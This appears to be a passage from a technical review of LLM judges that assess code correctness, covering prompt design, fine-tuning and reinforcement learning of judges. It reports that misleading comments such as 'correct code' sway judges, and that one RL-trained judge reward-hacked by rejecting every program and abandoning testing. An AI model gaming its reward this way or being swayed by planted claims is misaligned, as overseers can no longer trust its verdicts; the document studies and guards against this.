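Jin and Chen's prompts, which Farrag reused, ask for YES or NO before the explanation. If a model has no hidden reasoning, its explanation comes too late to affect the verdict, so the request for an explanation must itself have made the model stricter.

Mahmud's default format also put the verdict first. In 15 answers, a model gave a verdict, worked through the code and then reached the opposite conclusion. In one, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then wrote that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. When the models had to give the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

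Moving the reason ahead of the verdict and telling the model to trace the signals step by step together raised the accuracy of three short-answer models by 11 to 16 points. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%, mostly because it made fewer false rejections. Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on the same models. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict added 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the code after giving its verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by a point.

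Putting the reason before the verdict made little difference for models that already reasoned at length. It is easy to try with a small model that answers directly. However, the evidence comes from Verilog code, and the verdict takes longer to arrive because the judge has to write the reason first.

### Comments, names and tone

Comments and variable names can change a code judge's verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, edited correct and incorrect contest programs in five languages without changing what the programs did.

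The comment "correct code" had the most consistent effect. On Python programs, it cut Llama 3.1 70B's false rejection rate from 51% to 17% but raised its false acceptance rate from 17% to 42%. Llama 3.1 8B was more sensitive on average.

Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4o's false rejection rate on Java programs from 14% to 40%. Larger models weren't more resistant to these comments, which changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.7.

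Oddly, replacing variable names with 24 random letters usually made judges more willing to accept a program, although a person would find it harder to read. Adding eight unused functions also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate from 37% to 53%.

Asking the same model to write test cases before judging reduced these effects, especially on faulty code. But on unaltered programs it raised the false rejection rate from 20% to 36% and cut the false acceptance rate only from 37% to 30%, so the judge was less accurate overall.

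*Bias in the Loop* tested two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, on the harder problem of notes placed outside the code. The models had to choose between a correct and a faulty program, and the prompt described the first program favourably. The table shows how often they chose the correct one.

| Description of the first program | Coder-3B, correct one first | Coder-3B, correct one second | Qwen3-4B, correct one first | Qwen3-4B, correct one second |
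|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Long, detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Qwen3-4B was steadier, but only about 44% of the general-purpose Qwen setup's replies were in the required format, compared with about 99% for the code model. Many of the general-purpose setup's replies ran until they hit the length limit.

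This matters in practice because coding agents often describe their own work as complete, tested or improved. Removing these claims before the judge sees the code is one precaution. But comments can also contain information the judge needs, so it is better to run the judge on the labelled programs with and without comments than to delete them all. Another simple test is to add the comment "correct code" to the faulty programs. Any rejection that then becomes an acceptance is an error caused by the comment.

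Telling a judge what attitude to take can also lower its accuracy. Laddha and colleagues gave judges six different roles, including a strict and a lenient one. The lenient role cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. The strict role cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the six roles when it gave its verdict immediately. All these judges were given the correct answer for comparison, so the effect on code review could be larger.

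### How long to let the judge reason

Laddha and colleagues also compared verdicts limited to 10 tokens with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 judges that could work both ways, 8 did better on mathematics with the short limit, by 2 to 7 points on individual question sets. On general tasks, 8 of the 13 did better with the longer limit. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with reasoning.

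The likely reason is that the judge has a reference answer. Checking a number against the correct one takes little reasoning, and a long trace gives the judge more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. Deciding whether an answer about an ambiguous sentence matches the reference may take more reasoning.

Code review without a reference solution has no such shortcut. It seems closer to the tasks where reasoning helped, which fits reasoning models' better results on *CodeJudgeBench*. But Laddha and colleagues tested no code and no limits between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so their results don't show how much reasoning is enough. Qwen3 used randomness only for its reasoned verdicts, which may also have affected its results.

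More reasoning doesn't help every model. Extended thinking left Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on Mahmud's Verilog modules unchanged at 97.4%. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising the effort setting from minimal to highest increased GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades from 0.72 to 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.84 but used about four times as many reasoning tokens and cost four times as much.

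On a local machine, the main drawback of long reasoning is the time it takes. At 50 tokens per second, writing 8,192 tokens takes nearly three minutes, while writing 10 takes a fifth of a second. For paid services, Laddha and colleagues put the saving from the shorter output at almost 800-fold, but this assumes that the judge uses its whole token allowance and that reading the prompt costs almost nothing. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token and the prompt has 2,000 tokens, the saving is about 21-fold. It is smaller for the long prompts that code review often needs.

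### Showing the judge test results

Farrag also gave reviewers the results of running the examples in the requirement. For each example, the prompt listed the value the program returned, the expected value and whether they matched. False rejection fell by only 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.7. On the adjudicated labels it fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found a far larger effect with patches that a GPT-5.4 agent had written for real Python projects. They first gave six reviewers organised but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and what might be missing. They then gave the reviewers the official test results. The table covers 122 patches, 90 of them faulty, that the researchers had not used to choose the evidence format. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain".

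| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected, notes | Faulty patches rejected, test results | Correct patches rejected, notes | Correct patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

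The official tests were also used to decide which patches counted as correct, so a reviewer that read the results properly already had the answer. Guo and colleagues present the figures only as an upper bound. Farrag's examples were a few calls that a slightly wrong program could pass, and they rarely settled the disputed point. After seeing the examples, reviewers changed 96 rejections of correct programs to acceptances, but they also changed 57 acceptances to rejections.

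Small models can misread even decisive results. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 49 of 61 other patches, all of them correct, with the official test results in the prompt. In every false rejection that Guo and colleagues examined, the model wrote that the tests had failed when they had passed. If a test result settles the question, a few lines of ordinary code should act on it without passing it to the model.

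New work usually has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a system that doesn't need them. It rejects empty patches and patches with errors that a static checker can detect. A model then writes a test from the issue and the patch, and the system keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. The system accepts patches that pass the test and rejects those that fail. Llama 3.1 8B judges the remaining patches.

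On 121 of the GPT-5.4 patches, the system rejected 76% of the faulty ones but also 66% of the correct ones. Llama had to judge 85 of the patches, and it produced 19 of the 21 false rejections. The generated tests were also weak evidence. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were faulty, compared with about 70% of all patches that changed any code. Only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, which is about the same as the share of correct patches among all those that changed code.

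A reviewer that is allowed to run code may not run the program it was given. Farrag gave a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra the HumanEval programs and let it execute Python. The agent ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. It falsely rejected 18.2% of the correct programs, about the same as GPT-6 Luna without tools (16.8%). The instructions should tell the reviewer to run the submitted program on the input that is supposed to break it. Training can also teach a judge to run code, which a later section covers.

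### Panels and debate

Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from their five best judges, with each panel deciding by majority vote. The best panel scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and the worst scored 88.82%. A panel takes three times as much computation as a single judge.

Voting helps only when judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 10% of items wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points are items that all three get wrong, the majority is still wrong on about 8.1%. Laddha and colleagues express the same idea with a formula for how much the share of mistaken judges varies from item to item:

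```
variance = ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K
```

Here ε is each judge's error rate, K is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With three judges, the variance is a third of a single judge's when ρ is 0 and equal to it when ρ is 1. Some of the shared errors in this study may really be wrong labels, which no panel could correct.

Mahmud's results for circuit code are similar. A panel of three models from different providers scored 97.4%, no better than the best single model. Choosing the panel after seeing the results raised this to 98.2%. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model never improved accuracy and lowered it by at most 1.3 points. The effect was small because 93 to 94% of items got the same verdict all five times.

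Debate did worse than voting. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give verdicts, then criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. If the judges still disagreed, the majority decided. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness, scored 87.04%, while one copy reasoning alone scored 87.81%. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong judge can persuade one that was right, and that a yes/no verdict gives the judges little of substance to discuss.

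A second judge can still help a team trade one kind of error for the other. Suppose two judges each reject 20% of correct programs and accept 10% of faulty ones, and their errors are independent. Blocking a program only when both judges reject it cuts false rejection to 4% but raises false acceptance to 19%. Blocking it when either judge rejects it raises false rejection to 36% but cuts false acceptance to 1%. These rates will change less if the judges share errors, so the team should measure the pair together on its own labelled items.

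## Fine-tuning a small judge on labelled verdicts

A team with labelled programs can train its judge on some of them and test it on others. Crupi and colleagues did this with the Java programs from their 2026 study. They trained four judges, each with fewer than 5 billion parameters, on 19,484 programs, set aside 2,873 for validation, and tested the judges on 5,641 programs for 145 other tasks.

The researchers trained the judges to output the correct 0 or 1, making five passes over the examples. After each pass, they measured F1 on the validation programs, and they kept the version that scored highest. They didn't tune the training settings, so doing that could probably improve the results a little.

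### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

| Model | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B | 0.00 → 0.45 | | |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 0.35 → 0.57 | 36% → about 13% | 22% → about 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.46 | 48% → 8% | about 27% → about 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 → 0.49 | 78% → 15% | about 7% → about 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained | 0.54 | 23% | 16% |

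The figures marked "about" are estimates. Qwen's false acceptance rate is calculated from the 528 faulty programs it accepted after training, and the false rejection rates from kappa, as before.

Training made every judge better, but also stricter. Llama now rejects about half of correct programs. One likely reason is that 70% of the training programs were faulty, so rejecting unclear cases led to fewer mistakes in training.

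Training made Qwen 3B's acceptances more reliable, but not its rejections. On this test set, about 69% of the programs it accepts are correct, up from 48%. About 87% of its rejections are right, the same as before training. If only 10% of the programs were faulty, about a quarter of its rejections would be right, also unchanged by training. A team that wants a judge to flag bad changes in mostly good code would gain very little from this training.

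The comparison with GPT-4.1-mini also depends on the mix of programs. Qwen 3B has the higher kappa here, but its Youden's J is lower, at about 0.58 compared with 0.61 for GPT-4.1-mini. At a base rate of 10%, GPT-4.1-mini would have the higher kappa, at roughly 0.40 compared with 0.27 for Qwen 3B.

### The bugs that got through

Two of the researchers read 223 of the 528 faulty programs that the trained Qwen 3B had accepted. In 60% of them the judge had overlooked an error in the algorithm, in 11% a missing check for null values, and in 6% a wrong assignment. Static checkers can find some of the missing null checks, but catching most of the algorithmic errors would require a test or a better judge.

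Crupi and colleagues also tried to teach the judges why programs fail. In a second version of the training, the model had to produce both the verdict and a short account of the test run, such as the expected output, or the type of error and the line where it occurred. This brought no significant benefit.

That result is surprising, because Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Sifting through the Chaff*, had found a clear benefit from the same kind of feedback. Their judge, RankEF, is based on CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters. It learned two tasks together: sorting programs into correct ones, ones that crash and ones that give wrong output, and writing out what happened when each program ran. The training loss combined the two:

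```
loss = (1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × feedback loss,   with λ = 0.9
```

RankEF picked a correct program more often than CodeRanker, an earlier method that learns from the labels alone, when both used the same base model. For each contest problem, the judge picked one of 100 Python programs written by CodeLlama 7B. On the problems that CodeLlama had solved at least once, a random pick was correct 15.0% of the time, CodeRanker's pick 18.0% and RankEF's 23.1%.

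The two studies differ in programming language, tasks and base models, so the cause of their disagreement is unclear. Newer models may already contain much of what CodeT5+ learned from the feedback. When Crupi and colleagues trained RankEF on their Java programs, it reached a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the smaller Qwen 0.5B trained on labels alone. It makes sense to start with labels alone, which are also simpler to prepare.

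### Ignoring the uncertain verdicts

A trained judge's confidence helps show which verdicts to trust. When Crupi and colleagues ignored verdicts with confidence below 0.9, more than 80% of Llama's acceptances and about 90% of its rejections were right. With every verdict counted, the figures would be roughly 73% and 81%.

The drawback is that some programs get no verdict. At the same threshold, Qwen 3B gave no verdict on 7% of the programs, Gemma on 21% and Llama on 25%. The models use the scale differently, so each needs its own threshold, chosen on validation data.

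Crupi and colleagues suggest that a judge could flag committed code only when it is confident. But they measured precision on programs that were mostly faulty. If confident rejections are right 90% of the time when 70% of the programs are faulty, they would be right only about 30% of the time when 10% are.

### Picking one program out of ten

These judges are better suited to choosing among several programs for the same task. A program's score is the judge's confidence, p, if the judge calls it correct, and 1 − p if the judge calls it wrong. The system returns the program with the highest score. With several judges, it multiplies their scores. Some judges are always more confident than others, so Crupi and colleagues first rescaled each judge's confidence to run from 0 to 1, using its lowest and highest values on the validation set.

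If applied literally, the rescaling can rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose a judge's confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1. A "wrong" verdict with confidence 0.55 is rescaled to 0.1, so the program scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A "correct" verdict with confidence 0.9 is rescaled to 0.8, so that program scores only 0.8 and ranks below the one the judge doubtfully rejected. With a single judge, ranking programs by the unscaled probability of the answer 1 avoids this problem.

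The table shows how often the returned program passed its tests. The judge is the trained Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, and the last column gives the pass rate when a larger model from the author model's family writes one program.

| Author | One program | Judge picks from ten | RankEF picks from ten | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% (33B) |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 36.2% | 47.3% | 43.2% | 42.4% (8B) |
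| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36.1% | 52.1% | 45.2% | 48.7% (32B) |
| Phi-4 mini 3.8B | 20.0% | 40.6% | 33.1% | 31.6% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 47.2% | 43.0% | 54.3% (27B) |

In four of the five families, the small author and its judge did better than the larger model, though for DeepSeek Coder the difference was not significant. Gemma gained the least because it often wrote nearly the same program ten times, which left the judge little to choose from. Adding a second and third judge made hardly any difference for most authors, and for Qwen it lowered the result from 52.1% to 49.7%.

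The lead over the larger models is less certain than the gain over a single program. The larger models had only one attempt each, and would probably also improve if a judge could pick from ten. Crupi and colleagues ran each of the 145 tasks ten times and treated the 1,450 runs as independent in their significance tests, although runs of the same task are likely to be similar. Qwen's lead of 3.4 points is about five tasks. The larger models were also faster, taking 3 to 9 seconds per program on their more expensive cards.

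A judge with a kappa of 0.57 can help this much because it only has to rank one correct program first. If three of ten programs are correct, the judge has Qwen's error rates after training and makes its errors independently, and the system picks at random among the programs the judge accepts, the pick is correct about 73% of the time, compared with 30% without a judge. Real gains are smaller, partly because for some tasks all ten programs are wrong.

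### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

A label of 0 or 1 doesn't show a judge how to reach the verdict. In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues instead trained small judges to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. R1 judged Python programs written by two small Qwen coding models, without seeing any test results. The researchers kept a judgement only if it agreed with the tests and a second large model found its reasoning coherent. They then balanced the set, leaving 17,000 examples, half of them correct programs.

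They trained two judges, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, starting from small models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. The table gives the judges' accuracy on three test sets. The third, BigCodeBench, contains tasks that use many different software libraries.

| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant judge | 75.0% | 65.9% | 59.9% |
| 1.5B before training | 72.8% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
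| 1.5B after training | 84.2% | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| 7B before training | 81.6% | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| 7B after training | 88.3% | 80.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 80.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

The 1.5B judge improved the most with training. Before training, it did worse on two of the three sets than a judge that always gives the same verdict. Removing the doubtful reasoning from the training data also helped the 1.5B judge more than the 7B one.

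The 7B judge and GPT-4o perform similarly, although Yang and colleagues present the 7B judge as better. Their judges take a majority vote over seven runs, and they don't describe any such voting for the other models. On one RTX 4090, seven runs take about one second for the 1.5B judge and two for the 7B, so voting is practical here.

In some of the errors Yang and colleagues examined, the judge correctly concluded that a simple function worked, but then kept reasoning, assumed a requirement that wasn't in the task, and rejected the function.

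These accuracies can't be compared directly with the kappas of Crupi and colleagues because the language, programs and base models all differ. Nobody has yet trained the same small model with and without reasoning on the same programs, a comparison that would show whether the reasoning is worth the extra time.

### Learning which problems are hard

Training can also teach a judge to take the shortcut described earlier and reject most attempts at hard problems without telling good code from bad.

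In *Smaller Models, Smarter Rewards*, Groeneveld, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the output layer of Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion) with one that outputs the probability that a program is correct. They trained both models on Phi-4-mini's attempts at 3,984 Python problems and tested them on 465 others. They also made a second version of the data, in which they repeated the rarer kind of attempt, correct or wrong, until every problem had equal numbers of both, so knowing how hard a problem is gives no advantage.

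| Judge and training data | Accuracy, natural mix | Accuracy, balanced within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8B, natural mix | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| 3.8B, balanced | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| 14B, natural mix | 71.7% | 60.5% |
| 14B, balanced | 73.8% | 65.8% |

When trained on the natural mix, the 3.8B judge learned little besides how difficult each problem was, and it did barely better than chance on the balanced test. Balanced training helped both judges, but the 3.8B judge remained weak.

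Even so, all four judges helped somewhat in selecting correct attempts. A single attempt by Phi-4-mini was correct 45% of the time, while the attempt a judge picked from three was correct 50 to 55% of the time, depending on the judge. Groeneveld and colleagues left out problems that Phi-4-mini had never solved, so these percentages are higher than they would be in everyday use.

The kappas that Crupi and colleagues report may also partly reflect the judge's knowledge of how difficult each task is, since they didn't balance correct and incorrect programs within each task. But that knowledge can't help a judge choose between ten programs for the same task, so their selection results show that the trained Qwen 3B learned something about the code itself.

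Training on pairs removes the shortcut directly. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained judges that give each program a score r, using pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The loss for a pair is

```
loss = −log σ(r_correct − r_faulty),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Most of the training pairs contained a correct program and a faulty one for the same problem. A score that reflects only the problem's difficulty is the same for both, so the judge has to find a difference in the code. In some pairs, the faulty program was one written for a different problem.

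The 8-billion-parameter version scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs, though Zhu and colleagues measured this on attempts at the problems that had supplied the training data. In a separate test on four benchmarks, each judge picked one of eight programs. The 8B version picked a correct program 44.2% of the time on average. The 4B and 1.7B versions did so 39.8% and 38.2% of the time, less often than an 8B judge with general training (41.2%), so specialised training didn't make up for their smaller size in this test.

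Scoring the eight programs took 0.31 seconds per problem, about a tenth of the time needed to generate and run tests. These scores only rank programs, so a team that wants a verdict on a single change still has to choose a cut-off and measure both error rates.

### Other languages and stronger authors

Crupi and colleagues trained and tested their judges on Java functions written by the same five small models, so their results don't show how such a judge would handle other languages or the work of a strong coding agent.

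Some evidence suggests that judges can transfer between programming languages. When Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler to pick from eight programs by Qwen3-8B, its picks beat a single attempt in all five languages tested, by 8.0 points in Java, 5.2 in C++, 4.1 in Python, 3.6 in Go and 1.2 in JavaScript. The general-purpose judge came within two points of CodeScaler in every language, so the specialised training may explain only a small part of these gains.

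In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained scoring judges on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages. Many of the pairs were code from before and after a developer's change to a GitHub project. The test pairs came from other projects and later dates. On functional correctness, the 1.7B judge scored the better program higher in 82.8% of pairs, the 4B judge in 89.7% and the 32B judge in 94.3%.

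Most existing judges tested did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub than on contest programs, so a judge trained on short exercises may disappoint on project code. But the Themis judges were trained on all eight languages in this evaluation and only had to choose between two versions of the code. Also, language models rather than tests confirmed which GitHub changes were bug fixes.

There is little evidence on how well these judges assess code written by stronger models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 write new programs for 150 of their problems, and their judge's verdict stayed the same on 93 to 98% of them. They take this as a sign that the judge isn't biased towards particular authors' code, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right. A good judge should change its verdict when a stronger model replaces a faulty program with a correct one.

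Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on weaker models' answers stay accurate on stronger models' answers, though they used mathematics and multiple-choice questions rather than code or agent work. They trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to choose between a correct and a wrong answer by the same model. The weaker models solved 17 to 26% of the mathematics questions, and the stronger models solved 42 to 50%. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

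Training on the stronger group's answers helped, but the size of the gain depended on the method. Supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to that of Crupi and colleagues, improved the judges very little. Direct preference optimization, which shows the model a right and a wrong judgement of the same item and makes the right one more likely, improved them by up to 7.6 points. Judges trained on the stronger answers also judged the weaker answers about as well as judges trained on the weaker answers did, so using newer training data did little harm to performance on older answers.

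Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. A judge may therefore do better on a team's recurring tasks than on its next feature.

A team that switches its coding agent to a new model doesn't need to train the judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on weaker answers and trained them further on stronger ones with direct preference optimization. Two of the three then did about as well on the stronger answers as judges trained only on those.

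## Training a judge by reinforcement learning on checkable verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a judge using only a check of whether its answer was right, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs an answer for the judge to copy. For programs with good tests, the recorded test results provide that check. The judge reads a program, reasons in its own way and gives a verdict, and a script compares the verdict with the test result, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning.

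With GRPO, the judge reviews the same program several times, and training reinforces the reviews that end in the correct verdict. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful reading, so much of the design effort goes into keeping the average reward for guessing low.

### Picking the one correct program

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) makes guessing harder by having the judge choose from a list of programs. Each list has two to five programs written for the same contest problem, and the judge has to name the only one that passes all the problem's tests. The right choice earns 1, a wrong choice 0, and an answer in the wrong format −1. During training, the judge makes 16 attempts at each list.

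Open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote the programs in Python, C++ and Java. The 50,000 training lists contain only programs by the smaller models, and the wrong programs pass at most half of their tests. The judges were tested on four sets built from other problems. The first resembles the training lists. In the second, every wrong program passes 70 to 90% of its tests. The third contains programs written by larger models. The fourth adds misleading comments, such as a claim that a faulty program is the contest site's own solution.

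The test sets have equal numbers of lists of each length, so a random guess is right in

```
(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.1%
```

of cases. The table shows the results for judges that could write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning in training.

| Test set | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training lists | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong programs nearly correct | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
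| Programs by larger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Misleading comments | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

On the nearly correct programs, the 1.5B judge beats a random guess by less than 9 points, which is about 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the 14B judge gets about halfway. These cases matter most to a reviewer, since almost any test would catch a program that fails half its tests. When the judges compared every pair of programs in these lists, the rank correlation between their ordering and the true one was only 0.09 for the 1.5B judge and 0.31 for the 14B judge, where 0 means no information.

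Comparing a trained judge with guessing doesn't show how much of its skill came from training. The labels are also imperfect. Each problem had about 25 generated tests, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept problems whose tests correctly classified more than 90% of known correct and known faulty submissions. Some faulty programs could therefore still pass.

Training on lists seems to help even when the judge later compares only pairs. In a separate comparison of 7B judges on pairs of programs, the one trained on lists chose correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the one trained on pairs.

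### Which parts of the training are worth the money

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. In the full method, the judge writes long reasoning traces, makes fresh attempts as it learns, and learns from both wrong and right attempts. The table gives the average over the four test sets. The cost in brackets is the reported cost per training step times the 781 steps in a run, at $10.60 per hour for one H200 graphics card.

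| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% ($6,100) | 65.1% ($11,800) | 80.5% ($28,900) |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% ($460) | 50.1% ($1,600) | 54.3% ($7,400) |
| Stored attempts, no fresh ones | 21.1% ($4,600) | 55.9% ($5,000) | 73.9% ($5,500) |
| Right attempts only | 32.3% ($3,300) | 52.7% ($5,400) | 67.2% ($10,100) |

Long reasoning helps larger judges more. Without it, the 1.5B judge scores 9 points lower and the 14B judge 26 points lower. Much of this gap comes from the token limit, which was about 4,000 for the short-reasoning judges. Under the same limit, the long-reasoning judges led by only 2 points at 1.5B, 1 point at 7B and 8 points at 14B. The two kinds of judge also started from different models, so reasoning length may not explain all of the difference.

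Fresh attempts appear to matter most for the smallest judge. Training instead by direct preference optimization on a fixed collection of right and wrong attempts lowers the 1.5B judge's score by 23 points and the 14B judge's by only 7. But the 1.5B judge trained this way gave a readable answer just 43% of the time, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. Roughly half of its readable answers were therefore right, which is no worse than the full method's 44%, though it may have finished mostly on the easier lists. Its lower score seems to come more from failing to finish answers than from misjudging code. Fresh attempts help the judge finish because the format penalty applies to the mistakes it is making at the time.

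Dropping the wrong attempts lowered the average by 12 to 13 points at every size and made training unstable. When the 14B judge learned from all its right attempts, the average fell to 51.2%, because easy lists produced far more right attempts than hard ones and dominated the training. Limiting it to five right attempts per list raised the average to the 67.2% in the table.

For a team with a fixed compute budget, the 14B judge trained on stored attempts looks like the best choice. Its training takes about a fifth of the compute of the full 14B run, which would occupy Venkatkrishna and colleagues' machine of eight H200 cards for about two weeks. It also takes less compute than the fully trained 7B judge and is more accurate. On the nearly correct programs, it scored 67.6%, against 66.8% for the full 14B run. Each training was run only once, so differences of a point or so could come from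 chance.

### A list is easier than a single program

The prompt tells the judge that exactly one program on the list is correct, so the judge can work by elimination or pick the program that looks least wrong. It never has to decide whether a program is good enough to accept. False rejection and false acceptance rates can't be calculated from the scores.

In a test on new programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 recent contest problems, and each of 21 trained judges chose one per problem. A random choice was correct 15.6% of the time, and a perfect judge would have been correct 26.2% of the time. The trained judges scored between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best of them achieved 87% of the possible gain over random choice. But for almost three-quarters of the problems all 16 programs were wrong, and the judge still had to choose one. A system that used such a judge would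 need a separate check before accepting the chosen program.

The trained judges are available for download. One of the 7B judges has a licence that excludes commercial use, according to *GRPO-Think-7B-8k*, its model card from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT. This judge was allowed 8,000 tokens of reasoning during training, and it scored 65.0% on lists like those it was trained on and 53.2% on the nearly correct programs. INSAIT suggests it for a range of code-related judging tasks, but it was trained only on contest problems with one correct answer per list.

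### When the verdict is the only thing rewarded

Deng and colleagues trained a judge, Arbiter, for the harder job of deciding whether a single program is correct. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that fits on a workstation when compressed. Arbiter reads a contest problem and a program, and can run Python and shell commands before it decides. The training set has 20,000 programs for 6,145 problems. Only 15% of the programs are correct, and nearly half of the faulty ones score at least 76 out of 100 on the official tests.

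In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for matching the official verdict. The reward rose throughout, but accuracy on 400 separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also largely stopped testing. Its average number of tool calls per review fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of reviews without any tool call rose from 45% to more than 70%.

The judge had learned to reject every program. Because 85% of the programs were faulty, this earned an average reward of 0.85 per program without reading any code. Rejecting a faulty program earned the same reward whether the judge had tracked down the bug or guessed. Running tests also added a risk, since a review that reached the token limit earned nothing.

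Anyone training a judge this way should therefore monitor more than the reward. Measuring accuracy on a balanced set of unseen programs or counting tool calls would have revealed the problem.

The trial doesn't show that rewarding verdicts always fails, because its training set was very uneven. On a balanced set, always giving the same verdict would have scored only 0.50. *Aletheia* avoids this shortcut by using lists in which the correct program can be in any position, so no fixed answer is right more often than chance. Hu and Chong also rewarded only the verdict, with +1 or −1, when they trained their judge of agents' work, but they first taught it, using worked examples, to reason before answering.

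### Paying for a counterexample

In the final training, Deng and colleagues rewarded evidence far more than the verdict. A judge that rejects a program must also submit a short Python script that prints an input on which the program should fail. A separate system runs the script, checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and compares the program's output with that of a known correct solution. The judge never sees that solution, the official tests, or the result of this check.

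| What the judge gets right | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a faulty program | 0.05 | The verdict is right but could be a guess |
| Its script runs | 0.05 | An early step that a beginner can manage |
| The input is legal | 0.10 | Illegal inputs prove nothing |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 | This is the evidence |
| Names the type of failure | 0.05 | Useful detail, but the official type depends on which test failed first |
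| Accepts a correct program | 1.00 | There is no counterexample to ask for |

A proven rejection earns a total of 1.00, the same as a correct acceptance. The small early rewards let the judge start learning before it can find inputs that break programs. A wrong verdict normally earns nothing. The counterexample rule does not apply to programs that fail to compile, because they cannot run on any input. The written diagnosis earns no reward, because no script can check it, but a diagnosis longer than 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.05.

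Verdicts of "correct" and "faulty" need different treatment because the evidence for them differs. One legal input that produces a wrong output proves a program faulty, however many tests it passes. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove the program correct, because an untried input might still break it, so a judge that correctly accepts a program may still be guessing.

Arbiter showed this on programs that had passed every official test. One contest problem asks for an array of numbers in which given ranges have given minimums and maximums. The program stored each minimum in a list that began with zeros, and later tested for them like this:

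```
if (K_min[j] != 0) {
    // record the minimum constraint covering position j
}
```

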